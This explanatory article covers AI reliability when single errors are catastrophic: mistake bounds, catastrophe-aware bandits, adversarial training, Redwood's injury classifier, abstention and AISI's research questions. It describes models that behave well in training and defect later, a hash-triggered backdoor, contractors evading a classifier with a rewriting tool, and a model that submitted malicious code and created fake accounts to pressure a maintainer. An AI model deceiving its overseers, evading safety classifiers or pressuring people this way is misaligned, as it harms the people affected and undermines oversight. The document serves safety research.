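Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, splits the problem of making AI systems do what people intend into two parts. One is oversight, which means judging the system's behaviour well enough to train it. The other is high stakes, where a few bad decisions can do permanent damage before anyone can retrain the system. Daniel Ziegler of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, explains this split in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

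In a low-stakes setting, only the average quality of many decisions matters, so online training is enough if the oversight is good. Let $\rho$ be the largest possible loss from one decision, and let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the first. For convex losses, the total loss over $T$ decisions exceeds that of a well-behaved model by at most the order of $\rho k\sqrt T$. With a billion decisions, $k=1{,}000$ and $\rho=1$, this is about 32 million, or 3% of the largest possible total loss. If one decision can cause a loss of a million, the bound is 32 trillion, which is too large to be useful.

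Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Thousands of small decisions that nobody understands could still add up to great harm.

### When the errors come

In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano (2016) asked what can go wrong even if a learner makes few mistakes in total. Some situations may first occur long after training, so the model never finishes learning. What it hasn't learned does no harm until such a situation arises, but the situation could arise at the worst possible moment. He suggested designing systems that can withstand a few errors even if an adversary chooses when they happen. The alternatives were to give up supervised learning, which works very well in practice, or to find a much deeper theory of when errors occur.

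One counted mistake can also represent many bad decisions. Suppose people review a random 1% of decisions and the learner gets no feedback on the others. A fault then causes 99 unreviewed bad decisions, on average, before a reviewer catches one. A mistake bound of ten therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions. The total can be higher, since a fault has a 5% chance of escaping review for 300 decisions in a row. A model that stops learning after release has no such bound, because it can repeat the same error indefinitely.

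Random checks can miss an important error for even longer. In Christiano's example, an AI answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The overseer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the first answer if all three are consistent. The overseer then picks one half at random and repeats the procedure until only a single number is left, and a person can check whether that number is prime.

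Suppose the AI's only false belief is that 1 is prime. It then gives a wrong answer for every range that includes 1, but all its answers are consistent. The checks reach the number 1 only about once in 8,000 attempts, so the AI answers the main question wrongly about 8,000 times before anyone corrects it. Under the mistake bound, these wrong answers count as one mistake. Christiano concluded that overseers need a way to direct their checks towards the cases most likely to be surprising.

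He also considered errors whose timing is truly adversarial, though he admitted that the scenarios seemed outlandish. Training might select a model that performs well only because doing so helps it survive, and that model might behave differently once the stakes are high. Even a low mistake bound does not protect against the first such error.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

One response is to include catastrophes in the loss and look for a learner whose regret doesn't grow with their cost. *Online learning 2: bandit learning with catastrophes*, which describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's, does this for a *bandit* problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the results of its own choices. The payoff of arm $i$ on input $x$ is

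$$M(x,i)=R(x,i)-\frac{C(x,i)}{\tau},$$

where $R$ is an ordinary reward of at most $b$, $C$ is the risk of catastrophe, and $\tau$ is a small number that sets the tolerance for risk. With $\tau=10^{-6}$, a certain catastrophe costs a million.

The learner first explores in a phase where catastrophes are harmless, for instance because they happen in a simulation. It then chooses one arm to deploy. To find an arm within $\varepsilon$ of the best of $K$ arms, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a standard algorithm needs a number of samples of order

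$$K\Big(b+\frac1\tau\Big)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ten arms, $b=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\tau=10^{-6}$, the number of samples needed is about $3\times10^{15}$, ignoring constant factors. So many are necessary because random sampling rarely produces the dangerous inputs.

The proposed method instead draws inputs from a guess about where catastrophes occur, and caps the penalty for them. Suppose the guess gives every input at least $1/a$ of its true share of the risk. The number of samples is then of order

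$$K\big(b+a(b+\varepsilon)\big)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

or about 37 million for $a=100$. Any nearly optimal arm in this capped problem is also nearly optimal in the original one, and its average risk of catastrophe is at most $\tau(b+\varepsilon)$. For $\tau=10^{-6}$, that still allows 1,100 catastrophes in a billion uses. But the number of samples no longer depends on $\tau$, so the designer can set it to $10^{-20}$ at no extra cost.

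This result needs strong assumptions. Some arm must carry no risk of catastrophe, and the learner must know how often each input will occur in deployment. The guess must also be reasonably good for every arm, so somebody has to know roughly where the danger lies. A follow-up model drops the separate exploration phase and lets an opponent choose the inputs. In each round, the learner decides how likely it is to test its choice harmlessly instead of using it. Both its regret and its number of tests are of order $T^{5/6}$, whatever the value of $\tau$. Ignoring constants, the learner tests in a tenth of the rounds over a million rounds, and in a hundredth over a trillion. It still needs good estimates of how often to test each choice, and some choice must always be safe, which is a problem for a self-driving car in traffic because it can't stop whenever it is unsure.

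Exploration must also be harmless, which is not always true of real tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that models acted against real people outside its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

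### Making the errors happen in training

Christiano also proposed a method that needs no price for catastrophes. His *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. It assumes an overseer who can judge any record of an agent's observations and actions, including records of imaginary situations. Before each real episode, training goes as follows:

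1. Run the agent in every possible environment and look for catastrophic behaviour.
2. If the search finds any, add the record to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, begin the real episode.

If the agent learns competently, the number of corrections is at most the time it needs to learn the best catastrophe-free behaviour, plus the number of episodes. This resembles a mistake bound, except that every catastrophe it counts happens in an imaginary environment, so it doesn't matter when the errors occur or how severe they are.

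The search in step 1 takes exponentially long, so Christiano suggested replacing it with a second learner that tries to create situations in which the agent fails. The real episode begins after this attacker has failed $N$ times in a row. This is adversarial training, and its guarantee depends on the attacker. An attacker that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, and it might never produce some dangerous situations. Filan quotes an extreme example from a paper by Ziegler's team, in which a model misbehaves only when a standard scrambling function turns its input into a number that starts with 80 binary zeros. Finding such an input by trial and error would take about $10^{24}$ attempts.

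The overseer also has to recognise the failures. People may be able to do this for weak systems, but a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to them. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training. A reader of his essay pointed out that if the overseer judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environments end in catastrophe whatever the agent does, so no amount of training can succeed. The overseer therefore has to judge the agent's decisions as well, or the search has to exclude such environments. Christiano saw serious problems with adversarial training and didn't think it could work alone.

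*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores a different use for a catastrophe detector that is too expensive to run on every output after training. It aims to estimate the probability that the model behaves catastrophically on a given distribution of inputs, rather than relying on a red team to find individual failures.

### Redwood's injury classifier

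Redwood's *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training on a task where failures caused no real harm. A language model continued fan fiction stories by one sentence, and any sentence that introduced an injury to a character counted as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability of injury and blocked any sentence that scored above a threshold.

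They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked it in three ways and retrained it on the results. First, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier rated as safe. Second, GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased these passages, and people checked the paraphrases. Third, contractors rewrote passages using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that lowered its estimate of how likely the passage was to be injurious.

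Training on all three attacks roughly doubled the average time that contractors needed to find a failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Contractors' method | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. In a test set of 100,033 passages, of which 2,447 were injurious, the classifier missed two injurious passages before the training and two after. At that rate, it would miss about 20,000 in a billion passages, although the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

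Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a strict threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. This rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, but readers rated the stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. Rejecting harmless text matters little when the model can simply write another sentence, but it might matter much more in other tasks.

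In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He related the two measurements to two ways a deceptive model might fail. It could wait for clear signs that it was no longer in training, the kind an attacker tries to imitate. Or it could fail at random, so rarely that tests would probably miss it. The experiment made some progress against the first kind of failure but no measurable progress against the second.

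*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022) later said that the work "fell well short" of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. But a colleague using the rewriting tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to let it through.

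Even the doubled times may overstate the improvement. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had learned to spot signs of the contractors' writing instead of recognising injuries better. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, because the team had asked them to get the lowest estimate rather than describe the worst injury. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the final attacks, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. Ziegler didn't treat the result as evidence that adversarial training can't succeed, since better choices might have worked.

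Quintin Pope, a reader, replied that GPT-3 recognised the injury in the 40-minute example when he asked it to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood answered that this was unsurprising because the team had designed the passage to fool a different model. The relevant test is how easily someone with the tools can find a new failure in the model under attack.

More recently, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods reduced these problems significantly, including on tests the agents hadn't used, and beat methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. But they didn't eliminate the problems. The agents also worked on failures that public benchmarks can already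 recognise, so the study leaves open what to do when the overseer can't recognise a failure.

### Abstaining and irreversible errors

A system that can decline to act may avoid some failures that nobody anticipated. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can either abstain or act. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Acting is beneficial on familiar inputs, and the reward can change only gradually as inputs become less familiar. Even so, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret, because extremely unfamiliar inputs may be common enough to make the average loss infinite.

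Caution alone doesn't solve the problem if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and acting on these inputs always earns either 1 or −999. A learner that never acts may give up 1,000, while one that tries acting once may lose 999. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee low average regret in such cases. If the inputs instead come from a fixed distribution, their algorithm achieves low average regret by acting only on fairly familiar inputs where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. But the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is of little use for images or text.

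In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) considers a stream of ordinary inputs, drawn from one unknown distribution, into which an attacker can insert anything. The learner isn't told which inputs are the attacker's. It can abstain on the attacker's inputs without penalty, but is penalised for abstaining on ordinary ones. Under these rules, the learner can learn cuts on a line, for which no mistake bound exists without abstention.

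If some model labels every input correctly, Montasser's algorithm makes on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ errors and $T^{1-\alpha}$ needless abstentions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for any $\alpha$ the designer chooses between 0 and 1. Over a million inputs, $\alpha=0.5$ gives about 1,000 of each, while $\alpha=0.1$ gives about 4 errors and 250,000 abstentions. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because for certain very simple classes every learner that starts without knowing the distribution must make at least on the order of $\sqrt T$ errors or $\sqrt T$ needless abstentions. If no model is always right, the bound on errors in excess of the best model's is of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, which is never below the order of $\sqrt T$.

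A planner that relies on averages can also miss irreversible outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) constructs two environments with identical average predictions. In both, an agent can take a short route or a detour, but only one environment's short route carries a risk $p$ of getting stuck forever. A planner that uses only the average prediction must act the same way in both. If an episode lasts $L$ steps and the short route takes $T$, the planner's losses in the two environments add up to at least about $p(L-T)/2$. For $p=0.1$, $L=100$ and $T=20$, this is 4 steps. A planner that considers each possible outcome separately can avoid the loss if its model of the outcomes is accurate.

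Another approach is to require the learner to satisfy a safety constraint while it learns. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that its algorithm, SOOPER, meets such a constraint throughout learning and that its average regret still tends to zero. Safety then doesn't depend on a low average, but the constraint has to cover the harm that matters.

### The UK institute's research questions

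AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* says that online training "only provides an average-case regret bound: single errors could still occur." The agenda's questions include whether a system could apply similar techniques to candidate actions before carrying any of them out, how to keep a low error rate from rising after deployment, and how to restrict what a system can do when it still errs.

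AISI asks whether a system can abstain from answering unsafe questions while its overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret stays bounded. Abstaining removes difficult cases from the training data, so it can conflict with the overseer's learning. Montasser's second theorem is a partial answer for simple classification. It gives similar bounds when the learner sees the correct label only if it doesn't abstain, and it compares the learner's errors with those of the best model on the same rounds.

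For irreversible errors, AISI's agenda describes the goal as an algorithm with low average regret even if the environment contains traps and the learner's set of hypotheses doesn't include the true environment. Liaw and Plaut's learner has a safe alternative in every round, but such an algorithm might not. AISI also asks for bounds that connect an attacker's power to the severity of the worst resulting error, which could range from a typo in a medical note to a hundredfold overdose.

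AISI funds research on such questions through the Alignment Project, an international programme. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications and awarded 60 grants, and total funding has reached £27 million. The grants cover many fields, including learning theory, but none of the three projects the announcement describes in detail is about regret bounds or irreversible errors.
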